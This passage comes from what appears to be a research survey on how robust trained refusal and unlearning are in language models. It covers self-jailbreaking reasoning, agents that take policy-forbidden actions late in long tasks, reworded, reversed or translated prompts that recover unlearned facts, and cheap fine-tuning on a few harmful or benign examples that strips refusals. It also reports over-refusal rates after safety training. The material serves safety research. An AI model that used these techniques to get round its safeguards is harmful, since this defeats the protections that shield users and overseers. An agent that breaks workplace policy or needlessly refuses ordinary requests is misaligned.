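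The DeepSeek models are distilled, meaning they learned by imitating the written reasoning of a larger model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that such a model may pick up the form of deliberation without its full function. GPT-OSS-20B was trained partly with reinforcement learning and was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies. It is also more than twice their size, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences matters.

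The chain of thought can also help preserve a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, interfered with the activations that control refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Refusals held up better when the model's original reasoning was kept than when it had none. Reasoning that leaned towards complying could also carry some of the interference's effect into the answer after the interference stopped. They tested one small model on 100 prompts.

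This result can be reconciled with that of Yin and colleagues, who got more refusals by cutting the reasoning short. Yang and colleagues used only prompts that the model normally refuses, so the original chains probably contained reasons for refusing, whereas Yin and colleagues studied models that often ended up complying. In both cases the text of the chain seems to push the answer in the direction the reasoning has taken, and a longer chain can push it further.

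### Teaching a model to reason from written rules

Deliberative alignment aims to make a model's reasoning lead it to the right answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training the o1 models this way and gives two reasons why earlier safety training fell short. Models had to respond instantly, and they had to infer the rules from many labelled examples without seeing the rules.

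OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. That model then writes examples of reasoning from the relevant policy, and a second model with access to the policy filters out the poor ones. OpenAI fine-tunes on the remaining examples, with the policy removed from the prompts, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the second model helps score the replies. The first step resembles the training that led to self-jailbreaking in other models, but the later steps add practice in safety reasoning, which those models lacked.

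According to OpenAI, o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 at refusing disguised harmful requests, and also refused fewer harmless ones. In one published example, a user wrote a request in a letter-substitution cipher and told the model not to print the decoded text. o1 decoded the message in its chain of thought, worked out that the user wanted to hide payments from the police, recalled the rule against helping with crime, and refused. A model that had to answer immediately might not have understood the request in time to refuse it.

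The results are less impressive when a small model learns from another model's safety reasoning. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang trained six small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning written by seven reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion. The small models learned the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers. Whether a model answered safely depended partly on chance. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe ones more than half the time.

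The unsafe responses were also closer, in the model's activations, to those of the original model before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose the response least like the original model's from each set of eight, which reduced unsafe answers by 28 to 35 percent on average across three test sets. The gains persisted after another round of reinforcement learning. The safety training seems to have added a new way of responding without removing the old one.

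### Does more thinking make refusal stronger?

Refusal usually survives long chains of reasoning in models with good safety training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (OpenAI, 2025) found that the o1 models resisted attacks better when they spent longer thinking. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. But when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

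*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already robust gained the most from thinking longer. This fits the other results fairly well. A model trained to handle harmful requests can use the extra time to apply that training, while a model trained only on mathematics has little relevant training to apply and may use the time to justify complying.

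Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, measured how reasoning effort affects a model's responses when it must piece together a harmful aim from scattered fragments. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and counted a response as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful aim. When the prompt contained only the fragments, 72 percent of responses were safe at low effort, 91 percent at medium and 92 percent at high. When the fragments were spread through 64,000 tokens of unrelated text, the figures were 12, 40 and 63 percent. More reasoning helped more with the long texts, but even at high effort the model fully carried out over a third of the harmful aims in them.

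Chains of thought from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B suggest why. At low effort, the model put the fragments together but failed to recognise the result as harmful in 73 percent of responses. At high effort, with chains about twelve times as long, this happened in 13 percent. Fu and colleagues caution that this pattern is only observational and that better recognition may not be the whole cause. If it is the main cause, extra reasoning strengthens refusal by making the model examine the forbidden subject more closely.

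Safety training can also make reasoning models refuse too much. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original model refused 1.6 percent of them. The version trained on the STAR-1 examples, the same collection that Yong and Bach drew on, refused 36.4 percent, and the other version refused 41.2 percent. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) proposes having the model decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason. This kept refusal rates high for harmful requests and fairly low for ordinary ones. The approach is closer to an exclusion than deliberative alignment is, because the model makes the main decision before its extended reasoning.

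### Frontier models and long tasks

Most of these experiments used small open models, partly because developers of commercial models do not release the unaltered reasoning. The published evidence on the strongest models is mostly about how often they refuse, with little about how their reasoning contributes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports harmless responses to 96.3 percent of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the monitoring that Anthropic adds in its products. The model needlessly refused only 0.09 percent of harmless requests, so frontier developers seem to have largely avoided the over-refusal found in the small models. These figures combine runs with and without a chain of thought. In Anthropic's own app, where Opus 5 always reasons first, the rate of harmless responses was 98.5 percent, but the app also gives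 the model written safety instructions, and Anthropic attributes the improvement to them.

In many of the remaining failures, the user presented the request as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. Yong and Bach's models produced similar excuses on their own.

Opus 5 did less well over whole conversations in which a simulated user tried to steer it than on single requests. Without the app's instructions, it behaved appropriately from start to finish in 86 percent of conversations about child safety and 69 percent of those about suicide and self-harm. On single requests in the same areas, its replies were harmless 100 and 99.3 percent of the time. The gap exaggerates the effect of length, because one poor reply fails a whole conversation and the standard for an appropriate reply is stricter than for a harmless one.

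Developers also use language models as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri et al., 2026) tested 13 models in simulated workplaces where a policy forbade certain actions, such as sending customer records to an outsider. The researchers stopped the interactions after one, four or eight turns, or let them run to the end (14.7 turns on average), and measured how often the agent took a forbidden action. The rate rose with length for every model. Between one turn and the full run, it rose from 0 to 2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest model, from 0 to 4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, from 12 to 41 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 18 to 58 percent for Mistral Large 3.

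Some agents refused at first and took the forbidden action later. This was rare in the strongest models and much more common in the weaker ones, so an early refusal is a poor predictor of how a weak model will behave over a long task.

Longer runs also gave the simulated user more chances to apply pressure, which accounts for some of the increase. Opus 4.6 took a forbidden action in 1 percent of runs when the user's messages did not depend on its replies, and in 4 percent when the user adapted to them. Asif and colleagues tested obedience to rules in the prompt rather than a trained habit of avoiding a subject.

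A long context can raise or lower refusal rates. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that, in tests of agents, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5 to about 40 percent at 200,000 tokens, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to about 10 percent. Performance on ordinary tasks also dropped sharply, in some cases by more than half at 100,000 tokens, so some of the extra refusals may reflect general confusion more than caution.

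Agents on very long tasks must also periodically compress their record of what has happened so far. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns that compression can discard safety rules from the start of a task, because a summary that keeps only what helps with the task may leave out a rule that has not yet come up. Trained avoidance has an advantage over a written instruction here, because it is stored in the model's parameters, where compression cannot delete it. But agents on long tasks have problems besides memory. The survey also describes agents that ran a simulated vending-machine business, in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered, and these breakdowns showed no clear link to how full its memory was.

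## Does avoidance hold when the topic is reworded or only implied?

Trained avoidance usually carries over to questions that closely resemble the training examples. It often fails when a question is about the same subject but framed differently, such as one that describes a person without naming them, asks about a fact in reverse, or uses a different script.

A ban on modelling an agent would have to cover every way of referring to it, including indirect ones, because acausal extortion depends on what the AI models, whatever words it uses. An AI that never considers "distant superintelligences" but does consider "whoever is most likely to be simulating me" has broken the ban.

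### Why avoidance can stick to wording

Developers train avoidance from examples. In gradient ascent, one of the simplest unlearning methods, they run training in reverse on texts about the target, so that each step makes those texts less probable. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes methods like this one, which aim to remove knowledge, from methods that aim only to suppress it. In both cases, the forgetting part of the training objective measures only what the model does on the supplied examples, so a change that affects only those wordings can fully satisfy it.

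Suppose developers want a model to forget Stephen King, and train it on questions such as "Where was Stephen King born?" until it stops answering. If a user then asks where the author of *The Shining* was born, the question may not trigger the trained behavior because it doesn't contain King's name. The model can still connect the novel to its author and the author to Maine, and it may produce King's name if it writes a chain of thought.

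To close this route, the developers must also break the link from *The Shining* to King, then the links from *Carrie*, *Misery* and every other description that fits only him. The model must still know who played Jack Torrance in the film of *The Shining*, which Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) give in *RWKU* as an example of a fact that should survive. Many methods don't achieve this. According to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), methods meant to make a model forget a whole person often work as if they were removing separate examples, and their success depends heavily on the quality of those examples.

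### Forgetting famous people

RWKU is a benchmark for unlearning 200 famous people, with 13,131 test items about them. Some items are sentences with a blank to fill and some are ordinary questions. The rest, just over half, are questions altered in nine ways, which include using aliases, switching language, and giving a fact and asking for the person's name. Jin and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one, so a lower score means better forgetting. They also tested neighbouring facts that the model should have kept, where a higher score is better. These are the averages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that forgot one person at a time:

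| Method | Ordinary questions | Altered questions | Fill in the blank | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.4 | 77.7 | 85.9 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 46.7 | 39.1 | 79.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 21.0 | 24.8 | 33.4 | 72.6 |
| Training to say "I do not know" | 13.4 | 22.8 | 72.7 | 67.4 |

Negative preference optimisation is a variant of gradient ascent designed to do less damage to the rest of the model, but here it caused more forgetting and more damage to neighbouring facts. All three methods worked better on ordinary questions than on either of the other forms. The gap was largest for the model trained to say "I do not know", which rarely answered questions about the person but could still complete most sentences about them. It was trained only on questions, and its avoidance was largely limited to them.

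The altered questions include some standard tricks for getting past refusals, so their average result reflects more than rewording. Asking for the person's name was one of the most effective of the nine kinds at recovering forgotten knowledge. Research on how models learn facts offers a likely reason.

### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model could give the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name came first in training, prompting with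 the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one.

"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar pattern with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. The model can easily reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so the difficulty is with facts stored in its parameters, not with the logic.

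Unlearning adjusts a model's parameters gradually, as learning does, so one would expect forgetting to work in one direction too. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to the order of words in training and reports that training on both orders largely removed it. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that even models that can answer in both directions seem to store each direction separately. If so, unlearning could erase one and leave the other.

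Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, tested this on real facts from Wikidata, a public database. They unlearned each fact using direct questions only, then tested the models on other forms. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and here a higher score means more complete forgetting:

| Model and method | Direct | Reworded | Reversed | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before unlearning | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
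| Llama-3-8B, negative preference optimisation | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B, the paper's own method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, before unlearning | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B, the paper's own method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Forgetting carried over almost completely to simple rewordings but much less to reversed questions. Gradient ascent on Mistral erased the direct answers while leaving the reversed ones slightly easier to get than before. The paper's own method, which also trains the model to keep its answers about closely related facts, eliminated the multi-step answers but not the reversed ones. These results fit the idea of one-directional forgetting well, although they do not show how the models stored the facts.

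The reversal curse offers less protection in newer models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models struggled to answer reversed questions, but when given a list of options, they recognised the right answer as easily as they did for direct questions. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but could not immediately recall, and it helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions. A reasoning model that cannot immediately name a book's author may therefore still work it out, and the same process could help it recall a subject that developers had blocked only for questions asked in one direction.

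### Describing someone without naming them

In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) asked models about Elon Musk without using his name. In each question, they gave one fact about him and asked which of several other facts was true of the same person. They kept only questions that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly by identifying Musk, then applied three unlearning methods. Afterwards, the model still answered 58 to 69 percent of the questions correctly, and Musk's name appeared in at least 89 percent of its chains of thought.

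Two of the three methods barely reduced the model's accuracy on direct questions, so they are weak tests of whether avoidance survives rewording. Negative preference optimisation is a better test because it cut the overlap between the model's answers to direct questions and the correct answers from 0.31 to 0.11. The model still correctly answered 65 percent of the questions that didn't name Musk, and it named him in 92 percent of its chains of thought.

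With less famous people, the chain of thought never contained the forgotten name, but the model still answered 60 to 90 percent of the questions correctly. It apparently linked one fact to another without using the name as an intermediate step. A monitor searching the chain of thought for the name would have found nothing. Mentioning the name does help the model answer, though. When Maharjan and Liu told the original model not to mention the name while reasoning, its accuracy fell to 63 percent on 50 questions it had previously answered correctly.

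Removing the name also made questions harder for models that had not undergone unlearning. GPT-5.4's score fell by 21 percentage points on lesser-known entertainers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 17. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored 98.5 percent on famous actors, about the same as with the name. So in strong models, removing the name obscures only subjects that have little coverage in the training data.

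Training can target a model's internal representation of a person instead of particular wordings. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations associated with each person and trained the model to suppress it. They then tried to recover the person through aliases, descriptions, clues about relationships, other languages and several other kinds of question. In Llama-3.1-8B, these attempts succeeded 64 percent of the time before unlearning and 20 percent afterwards. After unlearning with four earlier methods, the rate was between 54 and 75 percent, and three of the four had raised it.

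That is a large improvement, but a fifth of the attempts still succeeded, and the method worked less well on small reasoning models. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned the forgotten person in only 3 percent of its responses, few enough to suggest that the unlearning had worked. But the probability it gave, at the start of a reply, to words associated with that person rose elevenfold.

### Other languages and longer chains of inference

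Translation is a harder test than paraphrase because it changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about invented authors and other material, made the models unlearn them in the same language, and then tested 173 other combinations of language and script. Representation misdirection, which pushes a model's internal response towards noise, removed at least nine-tenths of the access to the material gained through training in only 18 percent of the other languages. In the worst language, three-quarters of that access remained. A method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on material to keep reached the nine-tenths threshold in 71 percent of the languages. But on average it pushed answers below the level of a model that had never learned the facts, so it suppressed more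 than it needed to.

Sometimes changing the script was enough to get around the unlearning. After unlearning with Hindi questions written in the Roman alphabet, one model's probability of correctly giving an author's genre fell from 0.54 to less than 0.001. When the same question was written in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Small changes in English phrasing also mattered. For one fact, the right answer kept a probability of 0.83 when the request began with "Tell me", but 0.62 when it was a "What is" question with the details in a different order.

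Forgetting spreads between some languages, so avoidance is not tied purely to words. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that languages share internal representations and that unlearning spreads further between languages with stronger connections. Those connections may not match the boundary that developers want. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tested six methods, and none could reliably control how far forgetting spread.

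Multi-step questions give even less consistent results. A model that no longer gives Tom Cruise's nationality may still correctly name the continent his country is on. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that reach a forgotten fact through six forms of inference, and measured how much of the model's original accuracy each unlearning method removed. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, gradient ascent removed 29 percent on direct questions and 84 percent on questions that require reasoning backwards from something false, but only 7 percent on questions answerable by elimination. Another method, which concentrates on the first tokens of an answer, removed 80 percent on both direct and elimination questions, but nothing on those that require reasoning backwards. No form of question was consistently the hardest for the unlearning methods, so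 success on one form did not reliably predict success on another.

The same problem affects models that take images as well as text. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) separately scores several ways of reaching a model's knowledge about a person, because knowledge that can't be reached one way may still be reachable in another.

### Too narrow and too broad

Refusal has a similar weakness. Fu and colleagues found that 15 models refused nearly all explicit harmful aims, but on average refused only about half or fewer of those they had to infer. Stricter training made responses to inferred aims safer, but it also led models to refuse more harmless requests. The two safety-trained DeepSeek models that refused more than a third of harmless requests still gave unsafe responses to 18 and 45 percent of inferred harmful aims, compared with 66 percent for the original model. Stricter training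 had made them react to requests that merely sound dangerous rather than recognise dangerous aims.

The unlearning experiments show the same trade-off. Among the three RWKU methods in the table above, the better a method suppressed answers to ordinary questions, the more it damaged neighbouring facts. Dahal and colleagues found that instructing Llama-3-8B to behave as if it had forgotten a fact worked on nearly all direct, reworded and multi-step questions, but the model's score on unrelated facts fell from 0.73 to 0.27. When Maharjan and Liu unlearned Musk in a Llama model without a reasoning mode, its accuracy fell to between 35 and 40 percent on the nameless questions and to between 37 and 52 percent on the people it was supposed to remember, so most of the loss was general damage.

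*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that well-connected facts were easier to recall before unlearning, but were the least likely to survive a form of gradient ascent. It attributes this to such facts sharing parameters with many others, so that training disturbs them repeatedly. This suggests that developers could remove even a deeply connected subject if they accepted enough damage to the model. The finding also fits Yudkowsky's worry that removing one part of an AI's picture of the world would disturb the rest.

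A famous person is a fairly easy topic to train a model to avoid, because they have one usual name, a limited set of well-known facts, and many descriptions that fit nobody else. Distant superintelligences have no agreed name and few established facts, and an AI could describe them by their role in almost any problem about prediction, simulation or the origin of its own inputs. A narrow ban would miss most of those descriptions, while one wide enough to catch them would also cover ordinary reasoning about game theory, whether alien life exists, and how one party anticipates another in a negotiation. Arbital's behaviorist genie is deliberately broad, accepting limits on ordinary reasoning in order to restrict how the AI models minds of every kind. That leaves far fewer descriptions to anticipate, but the AI must still recognise when a problem that mentions no mind has become a problem about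 one.

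## How much further training does it take to undo trained avoidance?

Training aimed at removing refusals can succeed with as few as ten examples. Ordinary training on harmless material is less predictable. In some experiments it left refusal almost intact, while in others a hundred everyday questions and answers removed most of it. The result depends mainly on how strongly the training changes the model's parameters and whether the new examples teach the model to answer questions it would have refused before.

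Strangers can deliberately retrain a model to undo its avoidance if its parameters are public. The main risk for a private model is that its developer's own updates will undo the avoidance by accident, and the same would be true of a system banned from modelling distant superintelligences.

### Training meant to remove refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's paid service) and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. After training on ten harmful examples, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 50 percent for Llama-2. With 100 examples, the shares were 91.8 and 80 percent. The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents, and the one on Llama-2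 took five parameter updates. Another set of ten examples with no openly harmful content had a comparable effect.

Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train these models to be safe, so removing refusal took far fewer examples than installing it. Political avoidance is fragile too. Casademunt and colleagues found that unrelated honesty training removed much of a Qwen3 model's censorship.

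### Ordinary training on harmless data

The same 2023 experiments also trained the models on data not designed to do harm. One pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions with answers, raised the rate of worst-scoring replies from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6 to 12.1 percent for Llama-2. In both models, refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so an average can hide a subject where the avoidance is largely gone.

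Later work confirmed the effect but found that its size varies a great deal. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested four models and reported a substantial rise in harmful answers in every case. Fine-tuning runs of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in random seed gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

The method of training matters more. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two newer models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They either adjusted all the parameters or used LoRA, a common and cheaper method that restricts how far the parameters can move. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25 percent:

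| Model and method | Harmful answers: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all parameters | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all parameters | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

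The largest losses came from training that also damaged the models in other ways. After 5,000 examples with all parameters free to change, Llama answered knowledge questions little better than chance, and no developer would release it. Guo and colleagues also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) 2.5 times the one recommended in the official Llama-2 recipe. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that higher learning rates damage refusal more, and suggested a lower rate as a simple precaution.

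The LoRA result for Llama is more worrying in practice. Harmful answers rose from 6.2 to 44.8 percent, while general knowledge fell by only about three points. A developer who tested only the updated model's ability would probably have approved it. After 100 examples, the model had looked slightly safer than before, so a short trial run would also have missed the problem.

Ordinary training in mathematics and code was enough to make Yong and Bach's reasoning models comply with most harmful requests.

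### Which harmless data does the most damage

One explanation for these losses is that a few unusual examples pull the parameters in directions that conflict with safety. If so, removing those examples should protect the model. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking Alpaca examples with two published measures of conflict and training Llama on the 100 that conflicted least under each. This selection reduced the harm in most cases but never came close to preventing it. Llama still answered 53 percent of harmful requests under one measure and 67 percent under the other, compared with 76 percent after training on a random 100. In one version of the model that had received extra safety training, the selected examples did more damage than random ones.

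Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that harmless training data does far more damage when it consists of questions the model at first tends to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. Learning to answer these harmless questions can weaken refusal in general, including on dangerous requests that never appear in the training data.

One study fine-tuned three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, usually on 1,000 examples, and scored their replies to harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Training on plain Alpaca data left the scores on one standard test between 1.00 and 1.13, close to where the models started. Training on questions the models had tended to refuse raised the scores to between 2.08 and 2.82, and training on openly harmful data raised them to about 4.6 or 4.7.

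A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues isolated the cause more cleanly by varying only how strongly the model resisted the questions. They wrote four versions of the same 100 questions and kept the answers identical. Before training, the model refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent of the questions in the four versions. After training, its harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, in the same order. Training on the original questions left the score at 1.00. Each result comes from a single run, but the scores rose consistently with the refusal rate.

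Wang and colleagues' results for plain Alpaca data seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, who used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The training method probably explains much of the difference, because Wang and colleagues used LoRA in their matched comparisons, and 100 examples did no harm under LoRA in Guo and colleagues' study either.

A developer could easily produce the damaging kind of data by accident, since an obvious way to fix over-refusal is to train the model on good answers to the questions it wrongly refused. Two other datasets that Wang and colleagues built on the same idea had smaller effects. When the risky examples were mixed with ordinary data, most of the damage appeared only when they made up more than 70 percent of the total.

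The finding matters for a ban broad enough to block harmless questions about game theory or alien life. Developers would want to narrow such a ban, and the natural way would be to train the system to answer the harmless questions it had been avoiding. Nobody has tested whether this would also weaken avoidance of the forbidden subject, but the results on refusal suggest that it could.

### Adding safety examples

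Mixing refusals of harmful requests into the new training data helps, but it may not restore the original level of safety. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-scoring replies was 5.5 percent before any fine-tuning and 31.8 percent after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered the rate to 21.8 percent. Adding more made little further difference, with rates of 19.7 percent for 500 examples and 22.1 percent for 1,000.

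Adding harmless data of other kinds helps less. Wang and colleagues mixed up to 2,000 examples of mathematics or dialogue summaries with 1,000 damaging examples. This lowered the harmfulness score, substantially in some mixtures. But in all but one mixture, the model still responded to at least 79 percent of harmful requests without a recognisable refusal.

Repairing models after the damage worked much better in the tests by Guo and colleagues. Training on ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero in models damaged by training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after 5,000 harmless ones. General ability mostly held steady, but the team measured it with multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, which would not show whether the repaired models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

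If repair takes this little training, a company can manage the loss of ordinary refusals by testing its model after each update and retraining when necessary. This approach is more limited for a ban on thinking about a subject, because developers would need a test that detects the forbidden thinking, and the system might already have broken the ban by the time they ran it.

### Why refusal gives way

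In 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning often leaves a model's abilities unchanged and adds only a thin "wrapper" that alters how the model uses them. If so, further training could remove the wrapper without teaching the model anything new.

Refusal fits this description fairly well. Guo and colleagues decoded the activations at each layer of a safety-trained Llama model into words, before and after training it on 100 harmless examples, and compared the signals for words that begin a refusal and words that begin compliance. After this training, the refusal signal for harmful requests still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result in models that take speech as input, where harmless training suppressed refusal but preserved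 the detection of harmful requests.

Guo and colleagues also copied the final-layer activations of the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97 percent of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer comes just before the output, so replacing its activations would restore almost any lost behaviour. The quick repair with ten examples is stronger evidence, because so few examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch what a harmful request is.

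The wrapper account describes what survives further training better than it explains why harmless data weakens the avoidance. It also needs qualification, because general knowledge fell too in the harshest training runs, so the new training had changed much more than a thin layer of behaviour.

A related explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so further training that shifts those tokens can remove the refusal while changing little else. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) found that models lost more safety when fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of their replies more. Qi and colleagues, who documented this pattern in safety training, also developed a form of fine-tuning that limits changes to those tokens. They had to start with unusually small adjustments to the model, because the first few steps could otherwise break its safety before the constraint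 took effect.

If the damage were only in the early tokens, supplying them should restore refusal. Guo and colleagues began the damaged Llama models' replies with an apology. Harmful answers fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in a version that had received safety training on 10,000 examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in a version trained on only 256. The opening words therefore account for nearly all of the lost refusal in the first model and a bit more than half in the second.

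### Do models spring back to their earlier training?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation, which they call elasticity. They argue that a fine-tuned model tends to revert towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining uses much more text than fine-tuning.

The argument treats a language model as a way of compressing data. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, and one with a limited number of parameters has to divide its capacity among everything it has learned. When new data arrives, the model must give up some accuracy elsewhere. Losing accuracy on a small dataset adds less to the total storage than losing the same accuracy on a huge one, so the small dataset suffers more. Under their assumptions, this gives a simple relation, which holds for each dataset when new training disturbs the model slightly:

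size of the dataset × worsening of the model's fit to it ≈ constant.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force. Tice and colleagues used roughly 140 times as much text in the earlier training stages as in the fine-tuning conversations, so the relation would predict that a small disturbance harms the model's fit to the conversations roughly 140 times as much as its fit to the earlier text.

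To test the idea, they saved models at several points during fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions to imitate later ones, and later versions to imitate earlier ones. Going backwards was easier in all 27 comparisons, as measured by training loss, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

They also fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started the second stage behaving better but deteriorated faster. Among three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, this "rebound" was stronger in the larger ones. It was also stronger in models with more pretraining. If the trend continued, avoidance would become less durable as systems grew, which would be a problem for a ban meant for a superintelligence.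 But 7 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the rebound tests used data that directly opposed the trained behaviour, so they do not show what ordinary updates would do.

Results from harmless training give the rebound idea little support. If deeper safety training made a model spring back harder, the models with 10,000 extra safety examples should have lost the most. Guo and colleagues found no such pattern after training on 100 harmless examples:

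| Extra safety training beforehand | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 63.6 |
| 256 examples | 85.7 | 72.4 |
| 10,000 examples | 59.6 | 67.5 |

Both models did worst after the smaller amount of extra safety training. The ease of repair is also hard to reconcile with elasticity, because a model that was returning towards its pretraining state should have been hard to move away from it again.

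Elasticity may still describe what happens when someone deliberately trains against a behaviour. For ordinary updates, the evidence fits a refusal that depends on a narrow margin near the output, which almost any forceful change can upset. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to distrust early results, which is that training may at first avoid the parameters that matter for safety and then curve towards them. In its analysis, the loss of safety grows as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply that loss by sixteen. The LoRA results for Llama, with no harm after 100 examples and a lot after 5,000, roughly fit this pattern, but two measurements cannot confirm a fourth-power law. Training on all the parameters, however, did most of its damage within the first 100 examples.

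### Training a model to withstand further training

Developers can also prepare a model for later changes. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. It then repeats a cycle. It simulates someone fine-tuning the model on harmful data for 64 steps, measures how the altered model behaves, and adjusts the original parameters so that the same fine-tuning would do less damage next time. In simplified form, it looks for parameters θ that minimise

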